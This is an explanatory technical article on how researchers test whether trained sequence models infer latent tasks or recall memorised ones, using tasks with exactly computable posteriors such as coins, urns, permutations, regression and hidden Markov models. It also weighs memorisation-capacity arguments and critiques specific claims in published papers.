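# Testing for probabilistic inference with tasks whose exact posterior is known

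## What does it mean to ask whether a network infers or recalls?

An exact-posterior task is an artificial prediction problem for which a researcher can calculate the best possible prediction at every step. Researchers give these problems to sequence models, which are neural networks that read a string of symbols and output a probability for each possible next symbol. This is called next-token prediction, and large language models use it to produce text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network assigns higher probability to the symbols that actually came next.

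A language model that receives "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" will continue with "dog". Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, use a prompt like this to introduce in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to examples in the input without changing its weights. They ask whether such models learn new tasks from the examples or are "simply indexing into a vast set of known tasks" from training. The output alone rarely shows which, but the difference appears when a user brings a problem unlike any of those known tasks.

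### One coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, its probability of landing heads. The bias is the latent task, the hidden parameter that generates the sequence of flips. The prior describes how plausible each bias is before any flip. Here it is uniform, so every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The likelihood is the probability that a given bias assigns to the observed flips, which is θ³(1 − θ) for heads, heads, tails, heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to integrate to one. The result is the posterior, 20θ³(1 − θ), which peaks at a bias of 3/4.

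To predict the next flip, average the probability of heads over all biases, weighting each by its posterior probability:

∫ θ · 20θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 20 × (1/5 − 1/6) = 2/3

This average is the posterior predictive. In general, with a uniform prior, the probability that the next flip is heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula for its own coin example. The order of the flips makes no difference, so the two counts are a sufficient statistic: they contain everything about the flips that the posterior depends on. A prediction is correct only relative to a stated prior and likelihood. For example, someone who starts out as if four tails had already come up should answer 2/5 after the same flips, not 2/3.

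Now suppose that a trained network outputs 2/3 after heads, heads, tails, heads. It may be reusing a template for this string that training stored in its weights. There are only 16 strings of four flips, so a table of them would be small. The network may instead apply a short rule specific to the task, such as "add one to the heads, add two to the flips, divide", which would be useless on any other problem. Or it may compute the posterior as it reads the string, updating how plausible the different biases are after each flip.

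For the coin, the add-one rule gives the posterior predictive for every string of every length, so no test of the outputs could separate that rule from a fuller calculation. An answer of 3/4 would immediately reveal a cruder rule, such as predicting the share of heads so far.

Inference is much harder to tell from recall when a model is trained on natural text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) discuss a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gives its highest probability to "Polish". It would give that answer if it recalled a sentence about Curie, if it had a habit of putting a nationality after a name and "was", or if it worked out from the two examples that the list concerns nationality and not occupation.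 Nobody can calculate how probable "Polish" ought to be, because nobody knows the prior over kinds of document or the likelihood of a sentence under each. It is also hard to establish whether a given task occurred in a huge training set, as Xie and colleagues note. Synthetic data remove both obstacles, because the researcher wrote the program that generates them.

### What training aims at

The usual training objective, log loss, gives a reason to expect something like Bayesian prediction from a network that nobody programmed to do it. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what occurred. Suppose that, for each training sequence, the program draws a latent task θ from the prior, then draws a context c and a next symbol y from that task. Let p be the posterior predictive distribution at c, and let q be the network's prediction there.

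Among all the training sequences that begin with c, the hidden tasks follow the posterior given c, so the next symbol follows p. The average log loss at c is therefore

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

with the sums running over possible next symbols. The first term on the right is the entropy of the posterior predictive, which the network cannot change. The second is the KL divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting with q when p is correct. It is never negative: log x ≤ x − 1, so Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0, with equality only when q = p. The lowest loss at c thus comes from q = p. Since this holds at every context that training can produce, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the posterior predictive.

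After three heads in four flips of the coin, the posterior predictive has an expected loss of 0.918 bits, compared with 0.943 bits for the share-of-heads rule, which gives heads a probability of 3/4. After four heads in a row, the share-of-heads rule gives heads a probability of 1, so its loss is infinite if the next flip is tails. The posterior predictive gives heads a probability of 5/6, which keeps its loss finite.

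The loss does not contain θ, the network never receives it, and no step of training computes a posterior. Ortega and colleagues explain that drawing tasks from the prior and then hiding them produces next symbols that already follow Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit them. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove the same result for networks that take a whole dataset as input and predict the label of a new point.

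The theorem identifies the target of training but does not show that any particular network reaches it. Ortega and colleagues assume that the training sample is large, that the network can represent the optimal function, and that the optimiser finds it. Each of these conditions can fail. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose input was limited to the last few observations, and short windows hurt performance badly even though the Bayesian answer was still the target. The proof also does not apply to contexts that training never produces, such as sequences longer than any in the training set, because they contribute nothing to the average.

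More recent theory explicitly distinguishes the ideal predictor from the trained network. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a model's total squared error into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the model's distance from the Bayes-optimal predictor, and the posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that even a perfect predictor would have. Their title sounds stronger than this decomposition, which allows a Bayes gap of any size. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, state that a trained transformer (the network design behind current language models) only approximates the ideal. Experiments are needed to determine how close the approximation is.

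### The argument from a match

The case for inference, then, has to rest on measurement. It runs as follows.

1. For every context, the researcher can calculate the posterior and hence the correct prediction.
2. The possible latent tasks are too many for the network to store.
3. The tasks in the test are fresh, so none of them occurred in training.

Therefore, a network whose predictions match the posterior predictive is inferring the task from the context.

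Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, called problems of this kind "Bayesian wind tunnels". In one, the network is given input-output pairs from a random permutation of 20 symbols, one of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and must predict the output for a new input. Their conditions include a known posterior, a task space too large to memorise and, last, that prediction in context "requires genuine probabilistic inference". Taken as a premise, the last condition assumes what the test is supposed to show. The freshness of the test problems is a better premise, because a researcher can check it.

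The argument mainly rules out stored templates. It does not rule out a short rule. The uniform-prior coin meets all the premises, since there is a continuum of biases and a newly drawn one will practically never repeat an old one, yet the add-one rule matches the posterior predictive perfectly. A network that applies this rule clearly infers the bias in one sense, because it extracts from the flips exactly what Bayes' rule implies about the next one. If inference also requires an internal quantity that represents the posterior over biases, a match in predictions is not enough to establish it. Much of the disagreement about these experiments comes from switching between these two senses of inference.

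### Who made the comparison first

Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind supplied the theory behind the method in 2019, before it got its name, along with a small demonstration. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory state from one step to the next, on sequences of ten coin flips. Then they plotted its memory states beside a diagram of the ideal predictor, whose states are just the counts of heads and tails. They compared the two pictures by eye and reported a "striking similarity".

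A year later Mikulik and colleagues, also at DeepMind, measured how closely trained networks match the Bayesian solution. They chose ten prediction problems for which that solution is known exactly: coins under three priors (one of them uniform), three-sided dice, and draws from exponential and Gaussian distributions. They added four bandit problems, in which the network must choose repeatedly between two sources of reward. Every episode used a newly drawn parameter and lasted 20 steps. For the prediction problems, they fed the same observations to the network and the exact predictor, computed the KL divergence between the two predictions at each step, and summed it over the episode. Across 500 episodes and ten training runs per problem, they found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian solutions.

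Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2021, and a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. They modelled a document as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a symbol from each. A latent "concept" determines the transitions. They proved that, under stated conditions, the most probable prediction becomes the optimal one as the number of examples in a prompt grows. The proof assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, which the log-loss theorem does not establish. Their experiments measured accuracy, not distance from an exact posterior, and networks trained on five concepts failed to learn in context when the prompts came from new concepts.

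In the same year, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer to predict held-out points in datasets drawn from a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions. The process's posterior predictive has a closed formula, so they could check the network's predictions against exact answers. In their plotted examples, the network's means and confidence intervals were so close to the exact ones that the researchers marked the differences with red arrows.

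In 2022, Garg and colleagues tested a network on linear functions of 20 variables. They compared it with least squares, the optimal estimator in that setting. They also gave an early argument against memorisation as the explanation for the network's performance. The network was trained on 32 million weight vectors, each defining one linear function. The best match among them would have left an error of around 0.2 on a new function, but the network's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples in the prompt.

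In December 2025, Agarwal and colleagues described their paper as the "first empirical proof that neural sequence models can realize exact Bayesian posteriors". The claim does not hold as worded, because Mikulik and colleagues had compared recurrent networks, which are neural sequence models, with exact Bayesian predictors five years earlier, on fresh tasks from continuous priors. A later related paper, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), calls that work "a first targeted empirical comparison" of this kind. The claim also fails if it is restricted to transformers, given the Gaussian-process results. Agarwal and colleagues argue that earlier work could not tell Bayesian computation from memorised templates because natural language has no known posterior. This is a fair criticism of language studies, but the studies discussed here did not use language. Agarwal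 and colleagues cite none of the Ortega, Mikulik or Müller papers.

The 2025 paper does add a lot. It makes the argument against memorisation an explicit part of the design, sets harder problems than coins and dice, including hidden Markov models with freshly drawn parameters, and tests several network designs on the same tasks. Its small transformers come within thousandths of a bit of the correct entropy on the permutation task. Still, a close numerical match on a finite sample of tasks is weaker evidence than the word "proof" suggests.

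### What "Bayesian" means here

In much of machine learning, a Bayesian neural network is one with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. The networks in these experiments have one fixed set of weights after training, and the claims above use "Bayesian" to describe the function they compute from context to prediction. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that they are not claiming a posterior over weights. Both senses appear in an experiment by Müller and colleagues, who trained an ordinary transformer with fixed weights to reproduce the predictions of a Bayesian neural network.

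A network can have this property without containing anything that looks like a posterior. In *Bayes-filtered transformers*, Wei calls a transformer trained on such data Bayesian "by construction" but adds that it never explicitly represents a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues point out that different priors and posteriors can give the same predictions, so predictions do not determine beliefs about the task. For the coin, the exact predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are the same. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their trained networks end up in different states after the two strings, even though their predictions are practically the same.

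## How is a task built so that the correct posterior is known at every step?

The coin's posterior predictive fits on one line. Researchers build harder tasks with equally exact answers by following the same steps:

1. Choose a prior over latent tasks θ.
2. Choose the likelihood of each possible output under each task.
3. Fix the rule that decides which queries a sequence contains and in what order.
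4. Derive the posterior predictive for every context that these choices can produce.
5. Draw a new θ from the prior for every sequence, and generate the sequence from it.

Most of the work is in the derivation. It comes down to one quantity, the probability of a context c when the task is unknown:

P(c) = ∫ π(θ) p(c | θ) dθ

Here π(θ) is the prior and p(c | θ) is the likelihood. The posterior predictive probability of a next output y is P(c, y) / P(c), the probability of the context with y added divided by the probability of the context alone. For most priors and likelihoods this integral has no closed form, so researchers pick combinations for which it does. A prior is conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions, so each observation changes only a few numbers. The urn, Markov-chain and regression tasks below use conjugate priors, while the permutation and hidden-Markov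 tasks need only finite sums. The latent task can include the kind of rule as well as its parameters.

The rule for choosing queries matters because queries can reveal information about θ. Suppose a program lists a hidden permutation's input-output pairs in alphabetical order of output. After an output of D, the next output must come later in the alphabet, so a posterior that ignores the ordering is wrong. If the program chooses queries without using θ, their probability is the same under every task and cancels when the posterior is normalized. Aswadi and colleagues rely on this cancellation for the inputs of their regression task.

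Aswadi and colleagues never show a network the same sequence twice, but in some of their experiments all the sequences come from a small, fixed set of latent tasks. In those experiments, the derivation of the correct posterior has to use a prior limited to that set.

Comparing the result with a trained network's predictions is also an easy way to check it. No predictor has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive, so if the network clearly beats the reference on a large fresh sample, either the derivation or the data generator contains a mistake.

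### Permutations

A permutation of 20 symbols matches each input symbol with a different output symbol. In the task that Agarwal and colleagues use, all 20! permutations start out equally likely, and the sequence reveals input-output pairs one at a time. The likelihood is 1 for a permutation that agrees with every pair revealed so far and 0 for any other, so the posterior is uniform over the permutations that agree.

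Before the kth query, the context contains k − 1 pairs. They leave 21 − k inputs and 21 − k outputs unmatched, and these can pair up in (21 − k)! ways. If the new input goes with one particular unused output, the remaining symbols can pair up in (20 − k)! ways. The posterior predictive probability of that output is therefore

(20 − k)! / (21 − k)! = 1 / (21 − k)

The correct posterior assigns the same probability to every unused output and zero to outputs that have already appeared. A uniform distribution over n options has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so the entropy at the kth query is log₂(21 − k) bits. It starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 1 bit at the nineteenth query, when two outputs remain. The sequences end there because the twentieth answer would be certain.

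Agarwal and colleagues mistakenly write that the entropy "shrinks by one bit whenever a mapping is revealed". The first pair lowers the entropy from log₂ 20 to log₂ 19, a drop of 0.07 bits. The first ten pairs together remove one bit, because they halve the number of unused outputs. Only the nineteenth pair removes a whole bit by itself, and its effect would show only at a twentieth query. The mistake does not affect their measurements, because they compare networks with their formula for the entropy, which is correct.

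Uncertainty about the whole permutation starts at log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits, and the first pair reduces it by 4.32 bits. The posterior over tasks can therefore change a great deal while the prediction for the next query barely changes.

The formula also assumes that no input occurs twice. Agarwal and colleagues state this as part of the design, but they also report separate scores for inputs that had already appeared in the sequence. For a repeated input, the correct prediction gives probability 1 to the output it was paired with before, so the entropy is zero. If inputs can repeat, the number of unused outputs is 20 minus the number of distinct inputs so far, and a reference that uses only the position k would be wrong from the first repeat onwards.

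A new input tests elimination, since the network has to rule out the outputs that have already appeared and spread its probability evenly over the others. Because there is no noise, a single pair establishes a match, and the network never has to weigh conflicting evidence. A repeated input tests lookup. Agarwal and colleagues isolate lookup in a separate task, associative recall, in which the network sees 16 pairs of cues and targets and must then supply the target for a few of the cues, so the Bayesian answer is always certain.

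### Urns and Markov chains

Evidence has to be weighed when the same task can produce different outputs. One example is an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions p₁, …, p_K. A program repeatedly draws a ball, records its colour and puts it back. Under the usual prior, the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to one, every set of proportions is equally plausible. With two colours, this is the same as a coin with a uniform prior on its bias.

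If colour a has come up C_a times in t draws, the likelihood is the product of the terms p_a raised to the power C_a. Its integral over all possible proportions has a standard value:

P(c) = (K − 1)! × C₁! C₂! … C_K! / (t + K − 1)!

One more ball of colour a raises C_a and t by one each. In the ratio P(c, a) / P(c) almost everything cancels, which leaves

P(next is a | c) = (C_a + 1) / (t + K)

This is the add-one rule from the coin example, extended to K colours. Aswadi and colleagues use an urn with 12 colours. If four of the first 16 balls are red, the next is red with probability 5/28, or about 0.18, which is lower than the observed frequency of 0.25. For a Dirichlet prior with other parameters, each colour's parameter replaces the one added to its count, and the sum of the parameters replaces K.

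Even the exact predictor has a higher expected loss than an observer who knows the proportions. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies the same task with words instead of balls. Each document has a hidden topic, which is a set of word probabilities, and the words are independent draws from it. The add-one rule has an extra log loss of about (K − 1)/2t nats compared with an observer who knows the topic, once t is much larger than K. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) For 12 colours and 255 draws, this is 0.02 nats. Training cannot remove this loss, so the fair comparison for a network is with the posterior predictive, not the true proportions.

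In a Markov chain, the probability of the next symbol depends on the current one. The latent task is a table of transition probabilities with one row for each current symbol, and Aswadi and colleagues give each row its own uniform Dirichlet prior. The likelihood then splits into one factor per row, so each row behaves like a separate urn whose balls are the symbols that followed a given symbol. If b has followed a on N_ab occasions, and a has had N_a successors in all, then after a the probability of b is

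(N_ab + 1) / (N_a + K)

In the sequence A, B, A, A, B, A from a chain with two symbols, the first three As are followed by B, A and B. The next symbol is therefore A with probability (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 2/5. Someone who mistook the chain for an urn would count four As and two Bs and answer (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 5/8. The two answers favor different symbols, so even a short context can distinguish the two predictors.

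Aswadi and colleagues point out that the derivation treats the first symbol as given. If the program instead drew the first symbol from the chain's long-run frequencies, that symbol would carry some information about the table. The rows would then no longer be independent in the posterior, and the add-one formula would be slightly off.

Both families test whether a network can estimate a parameter that stays fixed throughout the sequence. The urn task requires one set of counts, while the chain task requires the network to keep a separate row of counts for each preceding symbol and use only the row for the current symbol.

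### Linear regression

The latent task can also be a list of continuous weights. In linear regression, each output is y = w · x + ε, where x is an input vector with d entries, w is the hidden weight vector and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Under the prior, the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

Stack the inputs seen so far as the rows of a matrix X, and the outputs in a vector **y**. The logarithm of the posterior is then

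−‖**y** − Xw‖² / 2σ² − ‖w‖² / 2 + constant

This is a quadratic function of w, and a distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian. Collecting terms gives its covariance Σ and mean μ:

Σ = (XᵀX/σ² + I)⁻¹  and  μ = ΣXᵀ**y**/σ²

For a new input x, the output is the uncertain weight vector times x, plus fresh noise. The posterior predictive is therefore Gaussian with mean μ · x and variance xᵀΣx + σ². The term xᵀΣx comes from uncertainty about the weights and shrinks as examples accumulate, while the noise variance σ² stays constant.

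With one weight, σ² = 0.25 and a single example x = 1, y = 1, the formulas give Σ = 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 and μ = 0.8. A weight of 1 would fit the example perfectly, but the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. At a new input of 2, the prediction has mean 1.6 and variance 4 × 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.05. At an input of 0, the weight makes no difference, so the variance is 0.25.

Like the urn task, regression tests estimation, but the network must also estimate several weights that each example constrains only jointly, and its uncertainty must vary with the query. The variance is in one respect easier to match than the mean, because the outputs **y** do not appear in Σ. A network could therefore get the variance exactly right from the inputs alone while getting the means wrong.

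A network that outputs a probability for each of a finite set of symbols cannot output a Gaussian curve, so researchers divide the range of y into bins and give each bin the area under the curve between its edges. Agarwal and colleagues use three weights, noise of variance 0.25 and 41 bins between −5 and 5. Under their prior and noise, this range covers about 98.5% of the probability, not the more than 99.9% they state. The missing 1.5% matters in a precise comparison unless values beyond the edges are handled the same way in the reference and the training data. Aswadi and colleagues use 256 bins between −10 and 10 and extend the two end bins to infinity so that no values fall outside.

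Binning can also affect the context. The Gaussian posterior is exact if the network receives the exact values of earlier outputs, but if it receives only their bins, each example gives only an interval containing y, and the true posterior is no longer quite Gaussian. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) constructs a transformer that approximates the predictive mean and variance and converts them into bin probabilities, and bounds its error in terms of the number of attention layers and the width of the bins.

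Linear regression with this prior always gives a predictive distribution with one peak. *Diffusion Transformers are Provably Optimal In-context Generators* (2026) describes an image task where the distribution can have two peaks. The latent rule transforms an image, and after a few examples the sign of the transformation is still unknown, so the exact predictive distribution has one peak for each sign. Further examples settle the sign and narrow the distribution. The task can therefore detect a network that predicts the average of the two peaks, which fits neither sign.

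### Hidden Markov models

Unlike in the tasks above, the hidden quantity in a hidden Markov model changes between observations. A transition table T gives the probability of moving from one hidden state to another, and an emission table E gives the probability of each symbol in each state. Filtering means updating the posterior over the current state after each observation.

Let α(s) be the probability of state s after the symbols so far. When a new symbol o arrives, the filter first moves the old belief through the transition table and then multiplies by the likelihood of the symbol:

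new α(s) ∝ E(o | s) × Σ T(s | s′) α(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible previous states s′, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. To predict the next symbol, move the belief through the transition table once more and average the emission probabilities.

Suppose there are two states. Each persists to the next step with probability 0.9. The first emits "1" with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3; otherwise they emit "0". Start with even belief and observe a "1". The probability of the first state becomes

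0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

Before the next symbol, the state may switch. The probability of the first state is then 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682, and the probability of another "1" is

0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641

If a "1" does follow, belief in the first state rises to 0.851. If a "0" follows, it drops to 0.380.

The order of the symbols now matters. After "1, 0" the probability of the first state is 0.380, but after "0, 1" it is 0.506, because the more recent symbol is stronger evidence about the current state. If the state never changed, both orders would give 0.432. A network that only counts symbols can compute the exact posterior for an urn but not for this task. Filtering therefore tests whether a network can track a changing state and discount old evidence at the correct rate.

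Agarwal and colleagues use five states and five symbols, with new random tables for every sequence. A header at the start of each sequence encodes both tables, so the network only has to infer the current state. A good score on this task is evidence that the network can read the tables and run a filter with them, but not that it can learn the tables from the symbols, which would be much harder.

The reference would also be much harder to compute. With Dirichlet priors on hidden tables, counts like those for the urn give the probability of the symbols along any single path through the states. But the path is hidden too, so the exact answer is a sum over all possible paths. With five states, a sequence of 20 symbols has 5²⁰ possible paths, about 95 trillion. When the tables are known, the filter avoids this sum because the current belief contains everything about the past that is relevant to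 predicting the future.

The program draws the probabilities of the initial state at random, but the header, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, contains only T and E. The correct starting belief is therefore the average of those probabilities under the prior, which is one fifth for each state. A reference posterior computed from the true initial probabilities would use information that the network doesn't have.

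Agarwal and colleagues define the reference entropy in one place as the entropy of the next symbol and in another as the entropy of the current state. These are different quantities. After the first "1" in the two-state example, the entropy is 0.942 bits for the next symbol and 0.845 bits for the state. A network trained to predict symbols can only be compared with the entropy of the next symbol.

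### When there is no formula

If the possible tasks form a finite list, a computer can apply Bayes' rule to every task on it and average their predictions, weighted by posterior probability. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.3, and both are equally likely. After two heads the likelihoods are 0.64 and 0.09, so the 0.8 coin has a posterior probability of 0.877 and the next flip is heads with probability 0.738. A uniform prior over all biases gives a similar prediction, 0.75. After a long run of heads the two predictions would differ clearly, because the two-coin prediction cannot exceed 0.8 while the uniform-prior prediction approaches 1.

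Aswadi and colleagues use enumeration whenever they train on a fixed set of tasks, which contains up to 65,536 weight vectors in their regression experiments. Cagnetta and Christensen enumerate their topics in the same way. Enumeration also works for a list of short programs if it is feasible to run them all.

For a finite list, enumeration is exact apart from rounding. Rounding can cause problems in long sequences. For example, the probability of 1,000 symbols, each with probability 0.1, is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero in ordinary floating-point format. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities avoids this. A larger error appears when a researcher uses a list to approximate a continuous prior. A finer grid reduces that error but takes more computation, since 100 values for each of eight regression weights make 10¹⁶ combinations.

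Monte Carlo methods replace the full list with a random sample from the posterior. One common method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, moves through parameter space so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Averaging over the visited points approximates the integral that has no formula.

Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, depend on this method for most of their references. They study statistical models used in practice, including regressions with skewed priors, factor analysis (which explains many measurements by a few hidden variables), and mixtures of Gaussian clusters. Unlike the networks discussed so far, which predict the next observation, each of theirs receives a dataset and generates samples from the posterior over the latent variables. As before, a program creates the training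 data by drawing the latent variables from the prior and then drawing a dataset from them. But here the latent variables serve as training targets, whereas in next-symbol prediction they never enter the loss.

For each test dataset, Reuter and colleagues compare 1,000 samples from the network with 1,000 from the reference. The reference samples come from one Monte Carlo chain when the posterior has a single peak, and from three chains per peak when it has several. A classifier tries to tell the two sets apart. A score of 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. On synthetic data, the networks averaged 0.568 for factor analysis and 0.825 for the mixtures, closer to the reference than any of the standard approximations in the comparison.

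A Monte Carlo reference has its own errors, including sampling noise. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the posterior over the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.178. The average of 1,000 independent draws from it would typically miss the correct answer of 2/3 by about 0.006, which shifts the entropy of the prediction by about 0.006 bits. That is larger than the gap between small transformers and the exact answer on the permutation task, which is a few thousandths of a bit. Reducing the noise to 0.001 bits would require about 32,000 independent draws, and a chain would have to be longer because its successive points are usually correlated.

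The other error is bias, which longer runs may not remove. A chain can stay near one peak of the posterior and never find another. Mixtures are especially prone to this because swapping the labels of two clusters describes the data equally well and creates an additional peak. Running several chains raises the chance of visiting every peak, but the share of chains that end up at a peak may not equal its probability.

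In their regressions, Reuter and colleagues replace the Monte Carlo samples with exact ones whenever the posterior has a formula. For the mixtures, they compare the networks only with Monte Carlo samples, so the score of 0.825 could reflect errors in the networks, those samples or both.

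## How large must the set of possible tasks be to rule out memorisation?

A match with the exact posterior is evidence of inference only if the network could not have produced the same predictions from memory. Agarwal and colleagues call memorisation in their tasks "provably impossible". For permutations of 20 symbols, they point to the number of possibilities, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The phrase "provably impossible" runs together four separate claims:

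- The network cannot store the permutations it met in training.
- No test permutation occurred in training.
- No test context occurred in training, where a context is the pairs revealed so far plus the new input.
- No short rule gives the correct predictions.

The number of possible permutations guarantees only that the test permutations are new. The number of training permutations determines whether the network could store them. Contexts repeat early in a sequence, and a short rule exists.

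### Storing the training permutations

Specifying one permutation takes about 61 bits, so the memory a network needs to memorise the training permutations grows with their number. Agarwal and colleagues give two different figures for that number. They mention 100,000 samples when describing the task, but their training protocol has fresh batches of 64 sequences for 150,000 steps, which makes 9.6 million. Storing 100,000 permutations takes 6.1 million bits, and storing 9.6 million takes 586 million bits.

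In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much transformers can store by training them on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict its training strings better than chance only by storing information about them. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (network weight). At that rate, the permutation network, with 2.67 million parameters, could hold about 9.6 million bits. The networks they measured that were closest to it in size had 2.12 million and 3.70 million parameters and stored 8.5 million and 13.6 million bits, respectively.

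The network could thus store 100,000 permutations with a third of its estimated capacity to spare, so the claim that memorisation is impossible is wrong if that is the number of permutations. Storing 9.6 million permutations would take 61 times its estimated capacity. This is provably impossible, because 2.67 million parameters of 32 bits each contain 85 million bits in total, too few for the list however the network uses them.

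Other estimates of capacity are lower, which makes the smaller figure borderline. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, which would leave room for about 87,000 permutations. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports 0.785 bits per parameter for two-layer transformers trained on random labels, or room for about 34,000. All these networks were trained on their data many times. With fresh batches, the permutation network is trained on each permutation only once, so it probably stores less than these rates suggest.

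A network with enough capacity to memorise its training set does not necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all division problems modulo a prime number. Some small networks learned to solve the other half at the same time as the training half, although their estimated capacity exceeded the size of the training set. Larger networks fitted the training problems first and solved the others later. Too little capacity therefore rules out memorisation, but only experiments that vary the number of training tasks can show whether a network with enough capacity memorises them.

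### New permutations, familiar contexts

Agarwal and colleagues test the network on 2,000 held-out permutations. Even with 9.6 million permutations in training, the chance that any of the 2,000 appeared there is about 8 in a billion. The test permutations are therefore almost certainly new, whichever figure for the number of training permutations is correct.

However, the network receives only a few pairs from each permutation and a new input. After one pair there are 20 possible inputs, 20 possible outputs and 19 possible new inputs, which makes 7,600 contexts. The table extends this count to more pairs and shows how often each context occurs in training on average, if the program picks the inputs in random order.

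| Pairs revealed | Possible contexts | Average occurrences in 100,000 sequences | Average occurrences in 9.6 million sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5,000 | 480,000 |
| 1 | 7,600 | 13 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 2.6 million | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 795 million | 0.0001 | 0.012 |

A lookup table could list every training context with the outputs that followed it. With 9.6 million training sequences, this table would work well after one pair, because it would have about 66 observations per context for each of the 19 possible outputs. After two pairs, it would contain nearly every context, but with fewer than four observations per context to cover 18 possible outputs. After three pairs, about 99% of test contexts would be missing from it.

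Of the 19 predictions in a sequence, 16 come after at least three pairs, so an average score over the whole sequence mostly reflects predictions that the table could not make. Correct predictions at the first two queries are weak evidence of inference, because a table could supply them. It therefore helps to report the error at each position separately.

### A million cases and one rule

A more compact table could ignore the order of the pairs, since order does not affect the answer. That reduces the 795 million contexts after three pairs to 133 million, which is still far too many. But for a new input, the answer depends only on which outputs have already appeared, not on the earlier inputs.

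After three pairs, there are 1,140 possible sets of used outputs, so only 1,140 different predictions can be correct at that point. Over all 19 queries there are 1,048,555 such sets, slightly fewer than 2²⁰. The number is largest at the eleventh query, when there are 184,756 possible sets of ten used outputs. Training on 9.6 million sequences produces each of these sets about 52 times on average. So at the eleventh query of a test sequence, the set of used outputs has almost certainly appeared many times in training, even though the permutation and the context are almost certainly new.

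To store the answers one by one, a network would need 20 bits per set to mark which outputs remain, or 21 million bits in total, about twice its estimated capacity. But it doesn't need to store them, because the same rule of spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs works in every case.

Following this rule does not require the idea of a permutation. Someone turning over a shuffled deck of 20 different cards should predict the next card in the same way, by giving equal probability to every card not yet seen. A network could therefore ignore every input and still match the posterior predictive whenever the input is new.

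Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calls a summary of the context predictively sufficient if the full context adds nothing to it for predicting the next symbol. A summary fails this test when two contexts share it but have different correct predictions. For example, one context might contain the pairs A→C and B→D, and another A→D and B→C. The used outputs are the same in both, and so is the correct prediction for a new input. Only a repeated input would reveal the difference between the contexts. If A comes up again, the answer is C in the first and D in the second.

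The posterior over permutations also differs between these two contexts. It can take about 1.7 × 10²¹ forms, one for each set of pairs that a sequence can reveal before a query, whereas the prediction for a new input can take only about a million. A network that matches the predictions for new inputs may therefore not be keeping track of the permutation at all.

### Is the short rule Bayes' rule?

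Dalal and Misra, who also worked on the permutation study, joined Parekh in using a related but harder task in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), where the network must also work out what kind of permutation produced the pairs. The three anticipate the objection that a network like this is "just counting constraints". They reply that Bayesian inference in their task is exactly this kind of counting, because the probability of the evidence depends on how many possibilities remain consistent with it, and that the network still has to update the count as each pair arrives.

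The reply also works for permutations of 20 symbols, where Bayes' rule and the uniform prior give every unused output the same probability. It would be unfair to fault a network for simply spreading probability evenly over the unused outputs, since a fuller calculation would give the same answer.

Agarwal and colleagues set out to learn whether sequence models perform "genuine probabilistic inference or task-specific heuristics". On new inputs in the permutation task, the correct Bayesian prediction is also a task-specific heuristic, so a model's agreement with it is not evidence for one description over the other.

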